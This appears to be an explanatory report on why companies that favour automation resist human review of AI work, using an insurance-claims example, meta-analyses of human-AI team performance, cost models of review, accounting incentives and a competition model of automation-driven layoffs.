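# Obstacles to human-AI collaboration in companies that optimise for automation

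## What collaboration and oversight mean, and how companies use AI now

Human-AI collaboration is any working arrangement in which both people and AI contribute to the result. It includes an analyst drafting a report with a chatbot and a clerk reviewing only the few cases that a program could not settle. Many companies buy AI chiefly to lower their labour costs, and they can easily come to see the people who check its work as another cost to cut once the software improves. Some of this resistance to human review comes from accounting and office politics, but some is justified because in some tasks a reviewer only adds delay.

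An ordinary insurance claim illustrates the choices. A customer whose kitchen has flooded sends in a form, photographs and a plumber's invoice. If the insurer has automated the task, software reads the documents, compares them with the policy, estimates the repair cost and pays or refuses the claim. No employee looks at it unless something unusual happens.

Under an escalation model, the AI still settles most claims alone, but the insurer has set rules for which ones go to an adjuster, the employee who assesses claims. These could be claims above a certain sum and a random sample of the rest. Under an approval model, the AI prepares a decision on every claim, and the insurer pays nothing until an adjuster approves it. Under a collaboration model, the adjuster and the AI work on the claim together from the start. For example, the AI summarises the policy and flags a plumber's invoice as high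 for the area. The adjuster rings the customer, learns that the plumber came at two in the morning, has the AI redo the estimate, and decides the claim.

The same software could be used in all four models. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study of 51 AI deployments, defines the escalation model as one in which the AI handles at least 80% of the work alone and people review the exceptions. Companies report quite different productivity gains from escalation and approval, though part of the gap may come from the kinds of task they use each for.

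### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, who at most sees exceptions. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do a task that the person still performs and is responsible for. A claim handled entirely by AI is a clear case of automation, and a claim that an adjuster and AI work on together is a clear case of augmentation. Escalation automates the claims that go straight through and leaves the others to people. Approval is harder to classify because the adjuster is responsible for a decision without having done the work that led to it.

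Business books tend to treat automation and augmentation as alternatives and to recommend augmentation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski reviewed three influential books that did so. They argued that the choice seems clear only for a single task at one moment, and that automation and augmentation depend on each other over several years or across neighbouring tasks.

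Raisch and Krakowski use hiring at the bank JP Morgan Chase as an example of change over time. Experienced personnel managers spent a year working with an AI system to find what predicts a candidate's later performance and to remove biased predictors. The bank then automated the assessment. Raisch and Krakowski expect that people will be needed again once bankers need data-science skills that played no part in the old employee records, because the automated criteria will then work less well and someone will have to rework them.

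The fragrance company Symrise is an example of people taking on new tasks next to an automated one. Its master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining the combinations that an AI system found in a database of 1.7 million fragrances, until the company could automate the generation of new ideas. The perfumers now enter the customer's wishes into the system before it generates ideas, then choose a formula and refine it with the machine, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

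A more recent case in Pereira and colleagues' study fits the pattern. A logistics company had seven employees working full time on vendors' invoices and wanted software to read the invoices. Its experts checked thousands of AI outputs on top of their daily work and explained every mistake. The finished system enters the data without manual processing. The experts' months of close work with the AI made this automation possible.

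Raisch and Krakowski warn against focusing only on automation or only on augmentation. A company that automates for quick savings pushes its competitors to do the same, and over time loses the experts it would need to change the process. If a company instead insists on augmentation everywhere, it takes on slow projects that often fail, and may keep spending on them to justify what it has already spent.

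Two successful cases, both from published accounts, can illustrate the theory but cannot show how often companies move back and forth. In support of the theory, Raisch and Krakowski also argued in 2021 that complex management work could not be fully automated, partly because a machine could do only the task it was trained for. General-purpose models have since removed that limit, but the arguments about changing conditions and neighbouring tasks do not depend on it.

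Companies also end up with a mixture because automation often does less than its sellers promised, and employees fill the gap. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026), a study of how organisations adopt automation, adopts the term "patchwork" for this labour. It also describes a habit of presenting automation as a quick fix for complex problems such as staff shortages. A company may therefore believe that it has automated a task when several employees are still doing unnoticed work to keep it going, in roles that no one designed.

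### Meaningful and nominal oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and adding a person to the process does not by itself do that.

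They distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where an adjuster takes over a claim that the AI cannot manage. Error detection is more demanding, because the adjuster has to notice that a confident, tidy refusal is wrong and override it (change or reject it). The most demanding is synergy, where the adjuster and the AI together decide better than either would alone. To achieve this, the adjuster must also keep the AI's correct decisions.

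Consider an adjuster under the approval model, whose screen shows a refusal and a button marked "approve". Stopping a wrong refusal takes five things:

- Expertise: the adjuster knows enough about water damage and policy wording to doubt the refusal.
- Time: there are minutes for the claim, and not seconds.
- Evidence: the screen shows the photographs and the relevant clause as well as the verdict.
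- Authority: the adjuster can change the decision, or halt the system if the same mistake keeps returning.
- Protection: using that authority does not put the adjuster's job at risk.

Oversight is meaningful if it meets all five conditions, and nominal if it exists on paper but lacks any of them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same distinction in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, writing that human review may remain nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Gaube and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. Protection is one of the five conditions because the reviewer usually works for the company, which saves money when nobody objects.

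Time is the condition that companies are most likely to underestimate. Checking an answer is often quicker than producing one, but *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), which revisits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic work on industrial automation, notes that operators often found monitoring a machine and diagnosing its errors more demanding than the original job. When machines were reliable, operators rarely saw a failure and stopped looking hard for one. Similarly, an adjuster who has approved four hundred correct decisions in a row is less likely to notice if the next one is wrong.

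Nominal oversight can be worse than none because it leads people to believe that someone is in control. At an insurer with nominal reviewers, managers and customers hold this false belief, and the adjuster is blamed for decisions that no one in that job could have stopped. Gaube and colleagues describe this as responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. It is unclear how common nominal oversight is, and Kasneci and Kasneci's perspective paper doesn't estimate its prevalence. Finding out whether a particular company has this problem requires a test, such as planting known errors among the AI's outputs.

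### How companies use AI now

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, regularly publishes data on how people use it, called the Anthropic Economic Index. Commentators in early 2026 often quoted two of its figures. Automation made up 77% of business use through the programming interface (API), which lets companies build Claude into their own software, and 45% of individual use on the Claude.ai website. The split between business and individual use is approximate. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the API traffic as mostly business use.

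The two figures are not directly comparable. The 45% comes from *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), which was released in January 2026 and analysed conversations from November 2025. The 77% probably comes from Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report, the first to cover business use of the API. Both are now out of date. The automated share of API use fell sharply in the February 2026 data, but the trade news site PPC Land attributed the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so it is poor evidence that businesses had brought people back into the work. On Claude.ai, the share of augmentation barely changed, from 52% to 53%.

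Anthropic last updated the index on 26 June 2026. The main text of that release gives no overall automation share to compare with the earlier ones. Instead, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for longer and more independent work, than in chat and in Cowork, another Claude product. About two thirds of that gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kind of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that long, independent tasks make up a growing share of all use, which points towards more delegation.

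None of this measures oversight, because Anthropic sees only what goes into Claude and what comes out, not what a company does with the output. One insurer might send every claim through the API and have an adjuster review each result, while another might send the same claims and pay out automatically. Anthropic's records of the two could be identical, and both would count as automation.

The categories also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic classes a conversation as automated if the user gives a plain instruction, but also if the user keeps asking for changes ("make it more casual"), which involves reading the output and correcting it. A long exchange also doesn't mean that the user is qualified to review the work. The payments news site PYMNTS ran the November 2025 figure under the headline *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, but Anthropic had found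 only that 52% of conversations were collaborative in form. The percentage also counts every conversation equally, whether it is about refusing a mortgage or translating a menu.

Interviews give a closer view of what happens inside companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around the AI. According to a Czech account, AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), most of the nearly 300 uses created value through more or better output, and a minority through cost cutting. The most frequent obstacle was too much AI output to check, with 49 mentions, compared with four for regulation.

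Pereira and colleagues found a harsher result. Headcount reduction was the most common outcome, at 45% of the deployments they studied, and the rest led to avoided hiring, redeployment or no reduction. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. One covers a single vendor's customers, interviewed by that vendor, and the other covers only successful deployments, mostly as the companies themselves described them, so neither shows what the average company does.

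Anthropic is an example of heavy AI use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agents are held up too, with 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there coming from agents waiting for a human.

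In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the Anthropic paper never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. This leaves a gap in the argument that the human is the problem, because an idle agent may cost very little. If a claim waits an hour for an adjuster and the customer would not have received the money before Friday anyway, the insurer has lost almost nothing.

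An insurer that decides to process claims without human adjusters may be right. Perhaps adjusters overturn few decisions, and the mistakes they would catch cost little and are easy to reverse. But the insurer may also favour automation because adjusters' salaries come out of the claims budget, while the cost of wrongful refusals appears a year later in the legal department's budget, and nobody has checked what the adjusters catch. The insurer would give the same explanation in both cases, that review is slow and expensive. This makes it hard to tell whether a company's preference for automation is a sound judgement about the task or a product of its accounts, incentives and habits, whatever the task is.

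## Deciding whether a person adds value to a task

The best argument for removing human reviewers is that they can make results worse, with cost savings a secondary benefit. On a growing number of tasks, AI working alone is more accurate than the people who check it, and those people sometimes override correct outputs. If they do so more often than they catch real mistakes, the company is paying for worse results. At an insurer, for example, this would harm customers as well as the budget.

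*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human and AI performance, describes a 2024 trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it barely helped the physicians. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap may well have grown.

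### What hundreds of experiments found

One trial proves little, but the average result across many experiments is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. An effect size is a measured difference between two conditions, such as adjusters with and without AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

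The g stands for Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. It puts accuracy, speed and essay grades on one scale. Suppose adjusters settle an average of 80 out of 100 test claims correctly, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 means that adjusters with AI would settle about 85 correctly. If the AI alone settled 90 correctly, a g of −0.35 means that adjusters with AI would settle 86 or 87. The AI would improve the adjusters' results, but the insurer would get more claims right by using the AI alone.

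Many companies run pilots that compare only staff who use AI with staff who don't. These pilots can show that the AI is worth buying, but showing that the staff are worth keeping requires a third group of cases, which the AI handles alone. Researchers often omit this group too. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI by itself.

Those 171 come from 54 experiments, so the negative result rests on much less evidence than the positive one. Vaccaro and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18, and leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the estimate to −0.20. The effect looks reliably negative, but its size is uncertain. About 94% of the large variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. AI agents also did the searching,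 reading and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which would catch major errors but could miss subtler ones.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI, and found a similar overall shortfall (g = −0.23). The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

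In one set of experiments, adding a person lowered the AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. If they are right, automation becomes the better choice for more tasks each year, because as AI improves, it outperforms people at more of them, as it did with the hotel reviews.

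Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a serious objection to this evidence in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that few gave people a chance to learn. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback. When participants got feedback and also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback it fell short (g = −0.31).

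The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. Even if the objection is right, it applies only to companies that tell reviewers how their cases turned out. Even after ten years in the job, an adjuster who never learns which claims were wrongly approved is in much the same position as the participants in the experiments with pessimistic results.

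A person also has to make different mistakes from the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) covers seven medical data sets and reports synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was better than the unaided experts, and the experts failed to correct its errors. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu paired people with image-recognition models and combined their answers by formula. The average gain was 4.2% for pairs whose errors overlapped little and 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, for pairs whose errors overlapped a lot.

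A practical way to judge whether a reviewer adds value is to ask whether they have information the AI lacks. An insurance adjuster who reads only the same photographs and policy wording as the AI will probably overlook the same things, while one who also rings the plumber has new information.

Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 data, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better partner). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, far too few to support a conclusion. Better evidence for dividing work comes from a 2024 experiment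 with two groups of participants.

### Which cases to leave to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for deciding which cases to automate and which to give to people, and tests it on fact-checking. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search Google, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw an estimate by OpenAI's model GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The economists had calibrated these estimates against the known answers, so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 0.8 were true.

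Calibration makes it easy to work out how accurate the AI would be alone. If x is 0.8 and a company accepts "true", it will be right 80% of the time. If x is 0.1 and it accepts "false", it will be right 90% of the time. At 0.5, either answer will be right half the time. The accuracy of automation is therefore x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

People's accuracy has to be estimated from data. Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person who sees the assessment x gives the right answer. They had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each and estimated V(x) from the roughly 45,000 answers. The rule is then to automate a case if the AI's accuracy at that x is higher than V(x), and otherwise to give it to a person.

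When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. Over all statements, people who saw the assessments scored 73.5%, and the AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People improved accuracy when the AI was uncertain and reduced it when the AI was confident, but a manager who looked only at the averages would conclude that they made no difference.

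Participants did worse than the AI answer displayed on their screen because they gave it too little weight compared with their own impressions. They could have been distrusting the AI or overrating their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by comparing participants' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. Overconfidence was a much larger problem than distrust. Removing it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for removing distrust. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's answer was certain than when it was completely unsure, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

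Professionals may go wrong for a different reason. An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, found that they judged their own ability about right but underestimated the AI. An insurer would need to know which problem its adjusters have. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might persuade an adjuster who distrusts it, but one who overrates their own hunches needs to see their own track record.

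In a second round with new participants, the economists compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

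Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's assessment, worked best. It beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people did add value. But showing them the AI's assessment added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same case. This supports an escalation model for tasks like this one and counts against the approval model.

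Better AI leaves less for people to do. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly, and the best mixed design would reach 86.7%. That design would still give people 13.9% of the cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but on most of these they would do only slightly better than the AI. People would have to make 139 decisions per thousand statements to gain three or four correct answers. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

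This is an estimate, because the economists ran no new experiment with people. They assumed that people shown Sol's assessments would respond as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o's. Those participants were members of the public who spent about 45 seconds on each statement, and an experienced adjuster with access to the customer's file might do much better. A company therefore needs to estimate its own V(x). It can take past claims whose correct outcome it knows, show adjusters the AI's assessment, have them decide each claim, and compare their error rate with the AI's at each level of the AI's confidence. If the adjusters add nothing even where the AI is unsure, the automating company's argument holds for that task, at least on accuracy.

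### What a test with known answers leaves out

All these results depend on an answer key, and even a key to facts from Wikipedia has faults. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. Claims, job applications and medical complaints are harder to mark, and scores don't measure everything a reviewer contributes.

The rule of automating confident cases can fail when cases are novel, for example. The rule works only if 97% confidence means being right 97% of the time, and a company can establish that only from past cases. Suppose a new model of home battery starts to catch fire in a way not seen in earlier claims. The AI may classify the damage as ordinary wear and refuse the claims with high confidence. None of them would reach an adjuster, because the rule sends only uncertain cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues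 note that a company can recalibrate the AI when conditions change slowly, but that wouldn't help with the first hundred battery claims. Margondai and colleagues count unfamiliar problems among the areas where people keep an advantage, though they add that it has been shrinking. Here, the adjuster's advantage may come less from reasoning than from being able to visit the house.

Accountability is another reason to involve a person. A customer whose claim is refused may want someone who can explain the decision and reverse it, and the law may require such a person. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it. But accountability is easily misused to argue for a reviewer on every case. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 41 government policies that required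 human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people mostly could not provide the required oversight and that requiring it created false assurance. A few people who handle complaints and can reopen any decision may provide more accountability than hundreds of reviewers who approve cases routinely.

Some decisions have no agreed answer. Suppose a policy covers "sudden" water damage and a pipe has leaked for nine days. Whether the insurer should pay depends on how generous it wants to be, how it weighs paying honest customers against preventing fraud, and what it thinks it owes people who did not read the small print. An AI can be trained to match past decisions, but its score will then measure how closely it follows the company's habits, including the bad ones. The fact-checking experiment avoided this problem because its statements were politically neutral and its participants had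 the same goal as the designers. With an insurance claim, the adjuster, the finance department and the customer may disagree about what a good decision is.

A person still doesn't have to look at every leaking pipe. People can settle the question once, write the answer into the rules and revisit it when complaints come in. But the automating company cannot cite a benchmark score as proof that the question has been settled.

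### When checking saves time

Even where people are needed, their time is limited, so it matters whether AI reduces their work or adds to it. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a company with junior workers and senior experts. Without AI, a junior asks an expert for help when a problem is too hard. With AI, the junior produces an answer and the expert checks it. If the answer is wrong, the expert still has to help.

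Call the expert's checking time t_v, the time for helping directly t_c, and the AI's error rate h. With AI, the expert spends t_v on every such problem, plus t_c on the share h that turns out wrong. This saves time if t_v + h × t_c is less than t_c, or, rearranged:

h < 1 − t_v / t_c

Suppose a senior adjuster needs 20 minutes to talk a junior through a difficult claim and 5 minutes to check an answer the junior has prepared with AI. The AI saves the senior adjuster time if its error rate is below a threshold of 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If it is wrong in 30% of these claims, the senior adjuster spends an average of 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 minutes a claim, which saves 9. If checking takes 15 minutes instead, because the adjuster has to reread the whole file, the threshold drops to 25%. With the same AI, the senior adjuster then spends an average of 21 minutes a claim, one more than without it.

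Under this rule, the time it takes to check an AI's answers can matter more than how often they are wrong. An AI that is wrong half the time can still save an expert time if its mistakes are easy to see, while a far more accurate one can waste time if checking each answer takes nearly as long as working it out. This fits a common complaint among the companies Anthropic interviewed, that there is too much AI output to check. It also means an insurer may gain more from having the AI show the relevant clause and photograph next to its answer than from a small improvement in accuracy.

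Xu and colleagues derive a separate rule for work that AI does first and an ordinary worker then checks. The AI saves labour if checking, plus the expected time for redoing bad outputs, takes less time than doing the job by hand. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, 15 to check and 24 to redo, the AI saves labour only if it is wrong in fewer than 62.5% of cases. The limit is stricter if the AI takes on work that the present staff cannot judge, because the company then has to pay for people with more knowledge.

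Both rules count hours and assume that checking catches every error. Xu and colleagues also stress that people can verify only what falls within their own expertise. An adjuster without that expertise might check a claim in one minute, and the formula would show a large saving while errors reached customers. The model also rules out skipping the check, because it assumes that an undetected error could cost far more than the task is worth. In practice, reviewers miss errors, and companies can choose not to review at all.

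### When review pays for itself

The following calculation combines these factors, using invented numbers. An insurer's AI makes a mistake in 2% of claims, and each mistake costs $500 on average. Each review costs $3. Reviewers correct 60% of the AI's mistakes, but they also introduce mistakes into 1% of the outputs that were correct, and each of those costs $500 too.

If the insurer reviews every claim, catching mistakes saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6.00 per claim. The review costs $3.00, and spoiling correct outputs costs another 0.98 × 0.01 × $500 = $4.90. The insurer therefore loses $1.90 per claim compared with no review. The spoiled outputs cost more than the reviewers' time, but a budget would normally show only the time.

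Now suppose the insurer can identify the 20% of claims where the AI is most likely to be wrong, and the error rate among them is 8%. Each review then brings in 0.08 × 0.60 × $500 = $24.00 and costs $3.00 + (0.92 × 0.01 × $500) = $7.60, for a net gain of $16.40. For a thousand claims, the options compare as follows.

| Per 1,000 claims | No review | Review everything | Review the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
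| Cost of reviews | $0 | $3,000 | $600 |
| AI mistakes caught | 0 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Mistakes remaining | 20 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| Gain over no review | – | −$1,900 | +$3,280 |

Reviewing a fifth of the claims leaves fewer mistakes than reviewing all of them. With these numbers, a review saves more than it costs where the AI's error rate is above roughly 2.6%. The other 80% of claims have an error rate of 0.5%, so reviewing them would lose about $6.50 per claim. An insurer would be right not to review every claim, but abolishing review altogether would give up $3,280 per thousand claims.

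The result depends on finding the risky claims. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the selected 20% will have the same 2% error rate as the rest, and each review will again lose $1.90. The result also depends on the cost of errors. If a mistake and a spoiled output each cost $5,000, reviewing everything gains $8 a claim, and a few disastrous errors can raise the average cost that far. If a reviewer's wrong objection only leads to a second look that costs almost nothing, reviewing everything gains $3 a claim even at the original prices. However, these figures leave out the cost of keeping reviewers motivated, which can rise as errors become rarer, according to research that Xu and colleagues cite.

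An insurer can estimate the AI's error rate by having its best adjusters decide a random sample of claims from scratch, and it can find spoiled outputs by rechecking a sample of overrides. The catch rate is harder to measure because an approved mistake looks the same in the records as a correct decision. But it makes a large difference, since reviewing every claim in this example would break even if the catch rate were 79% instead of 60%.

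## How accounting and competition favour replacing people

A review can pay for itself and still look like waste to the manager who funds it. In the insurer example, reviewing the riskiest 20% of claims cost $600 per thousand claims and prevented $3,880 in losses from refunds, legal fees and departing customers. The $600 appears in the claims department's budget as salaries, but the prevented losses appear in no budget because they never occurred.

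Suppose the insurer handles a million claims a year and the head of claims abolishes the review. The department's costs fall by $600,000 in the first year, and the saving is visible in the payroll. But the company now bears $3.88 million in losses that the review would have prevented, so it is $3.28 million worse off. Some of the losses arrive a year or two later as lawsuits, some as complaints to customer service, and some as policies that customers don't renew. The accounts don't link these losses to the missing reviewers, and by then the head of claims may have collected a bonus and changed jobs.

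Lost knowledge takes even longer to show. Adjusters who stop assessing water damage get worse at it, and new ones never learn. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on what happens to companies' expertise when they adopt AI, points out that this loss falls on the company that caused it. The paper therefore treats the loss as an agency problem, in which the person making a decision doesn't bear all of its consequences. A company can address this on its own, for example by charging the cost of wrongful refusals to the department that issued them.

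### When 85% accuracy is enough

The logistics company that automated its invoices openly put immediate savings ahead of higher accuracy. It receives more than 100,000 invoices a year from repair shops that service its refrigerated trailers, some by fax or phone. Employees used to check the work, enter the data and bill the company's own clients. Pereira and colleagues report that the AI system went live in eight weeks with 85% accuracy, created over $1 million in value, and reduced the staff on this task from seven to two. The system might reach 95% one day, but the president wanted to clear the backlog and told the team that "80% is perfect for us". The president also spoke of moving people to another bottleneck, so the other five may not have lost their jobs.

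Whether 85% is enough depends on whether the system can flag its errors. If the figure means that 15 in every 100 invoices contain a mistake, the company gets about 15,000 faulty invoices a year. Assuming 230 eight-hour working days, the original seven employees had just under eight minutes per invoice. The remaining two have almost 15 minutes per faulty invoice, which should be plenty if the system flags the right ones. If they have to search all 100,000 invoices for mistakes, they have about two minutes per invoice.

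Even if it corrects no mistakes, the company could save more than it loses. If the $1 million is a yearly figure, this holds as long as the average mistake costs less than about $67. But the company may not find out what its mistakes cost. A repair shop that is paid too little will complain, but a shop that is paid too much or a client who is billed too little may keep quiet. Complaints will therefore mostly reveal the errors that cost other people money. To learn about the rest, the company would have to check a random sample itself.

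The president's choice is sound if mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, and if someone looks for unreported ones. Stopping at 85% is a separate decision, and it makes sense only if reaching 95% would cost more than it saves. The improvement would prevent 10,000 mistakes a year, saving $100,000 at $10 each. An insurer that refused 15% of valid claims by mistake couldn't use the same reasoning, because its customers would pay for most of the errors.

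### The productivity J-curve

The savings from replacing people also look better than the alternatives because the benefits of working well with AI arrive late. Economists call this delay the productivity J-curve, after a 2021 model by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. A new technology needs a lot of complementary work, such as redesigning processes and training staff. Companies pay for this work upfront, but their accounts rarely record what it creates as an asset. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in a J shape.

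Suppose 100 adjusters settle 100,000 claims a year. In the first year with AI, they spend a tenth of their time documenting how they work, correcting the system and learning to use it, so they settle only 90,000. Measured productivity has fallen by 10%, although the insurer now has a documented process and better-trained staff. Two years later, the same adjusters settle 130,000 claims. Measured productivity is now too high, because it leaves out the earlier investment that made the increase possible.

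Companies spend up to $10 on such hidden intangibles for every $1 they spend on technology, according to research that Pereira and colleagues cite. When they asked practitioners what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned change management, data quality or process redesign. At least one failed attempt preceded 61% of the successful projects, and companies usually leave the cost of such failures out of the successful project's return on investment.

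A manager who has to show results during the dip has few good numbers to present, and a smaller payroll is one of them. But cutting staff then can remove the people doing the redesign, so the later gains never come. The J-curve can also serve as an excuse, because in its first year a project that will eventually produce gains looks much like one that never will, and the manager of either can say the gains are coming. It helps to decide beforehand what should improve during the dip, such as the AI's error rate or the time it takes to check a claim.

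### Investors, taxes and layoffs in advance

Some companies cut staff before they know how well AI can do the work. In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, argued that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more, and expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. His claim was a forecast, because the remaining employees had not yet run the company at that size. Block's shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading. The company published its quarterly results on the same day, so the layoffs may not explain the whole rise. Even so, other executives could easily conclude that investors reward such cuts immediately.

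It is hard to say how many layoffs are of this kind. Pereira and colleagues cite US payroll data in which employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Employers may have hired fewer of them because AI was already doing the work or because they expected it to soon. Pereira and colleagues also cite a 2025 MIT study that found no measurable financial effect from 95% of generative AI pilots. Together, these findings suggest that some employers acted on expectations, though according to the J-curve, even good projects have disappointing early results.

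Acting on expectations about AI can be reasonable, because AI has improved quickly and a company that plans its staffing a year ahead has to guess what the software will be able to do by then. The company can limit the harm from a wrong guess by not replacing people who leave, or by moving staff to other work first. Dismissing half the workforce is much harder to undo, and some companies have had to reverse such cuts.

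Taxes may add to the pressure to replace people, though economists disagree. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to end full deductions for equipment investment and to tax automating technology. Sanders's report cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that the US tax code favours automation. Michel, in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, replies that letting companies deduct their investments immediately is equal treatment, not a handout. His reply is supported by the fact that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel also rejects the broader claim that the code undertaxes capital relative to labour.

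The dispute over deductions hardly matters to a company that rents AI by usage, because the fees are an ordinary expense, just as wages are. But a US employer still pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and nothing comparable on software fees, so replacing a clerk who earns $60,000 saves $4,590 in tax. This makes automation slightly more attractive, though the tax saving is small compared with the salary, which is 13 times as large.

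### Why competitors automate more than is good for them

Competition can push companies to automate even when they would all earn more by automating less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how this happens in a mathematical model where workers are also customers. A company that replaces an employee keeps the whole saving, but the employee's lost spending hurts every company in the market.

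The model has N identical firms, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- s is what a firm saves on each automated task, the wage minus the cost of AI.
- l is the spending that the whole sector loses on each automated task.
- N is the number of firms. They share the market equally, so each firm bears l/N of the loss it causes.
- k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the work rises as a firm moves from easy tasks to hard ones.

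If s = 0.7, l = 0.35, k = 1 and N = 10, a firm that automates a task costing $100 in wages pays $30 for AI to do it and saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits, and so is $70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so the ten firms together lose $35 in sales. The firm that automated the task loses only $3.50 of that.

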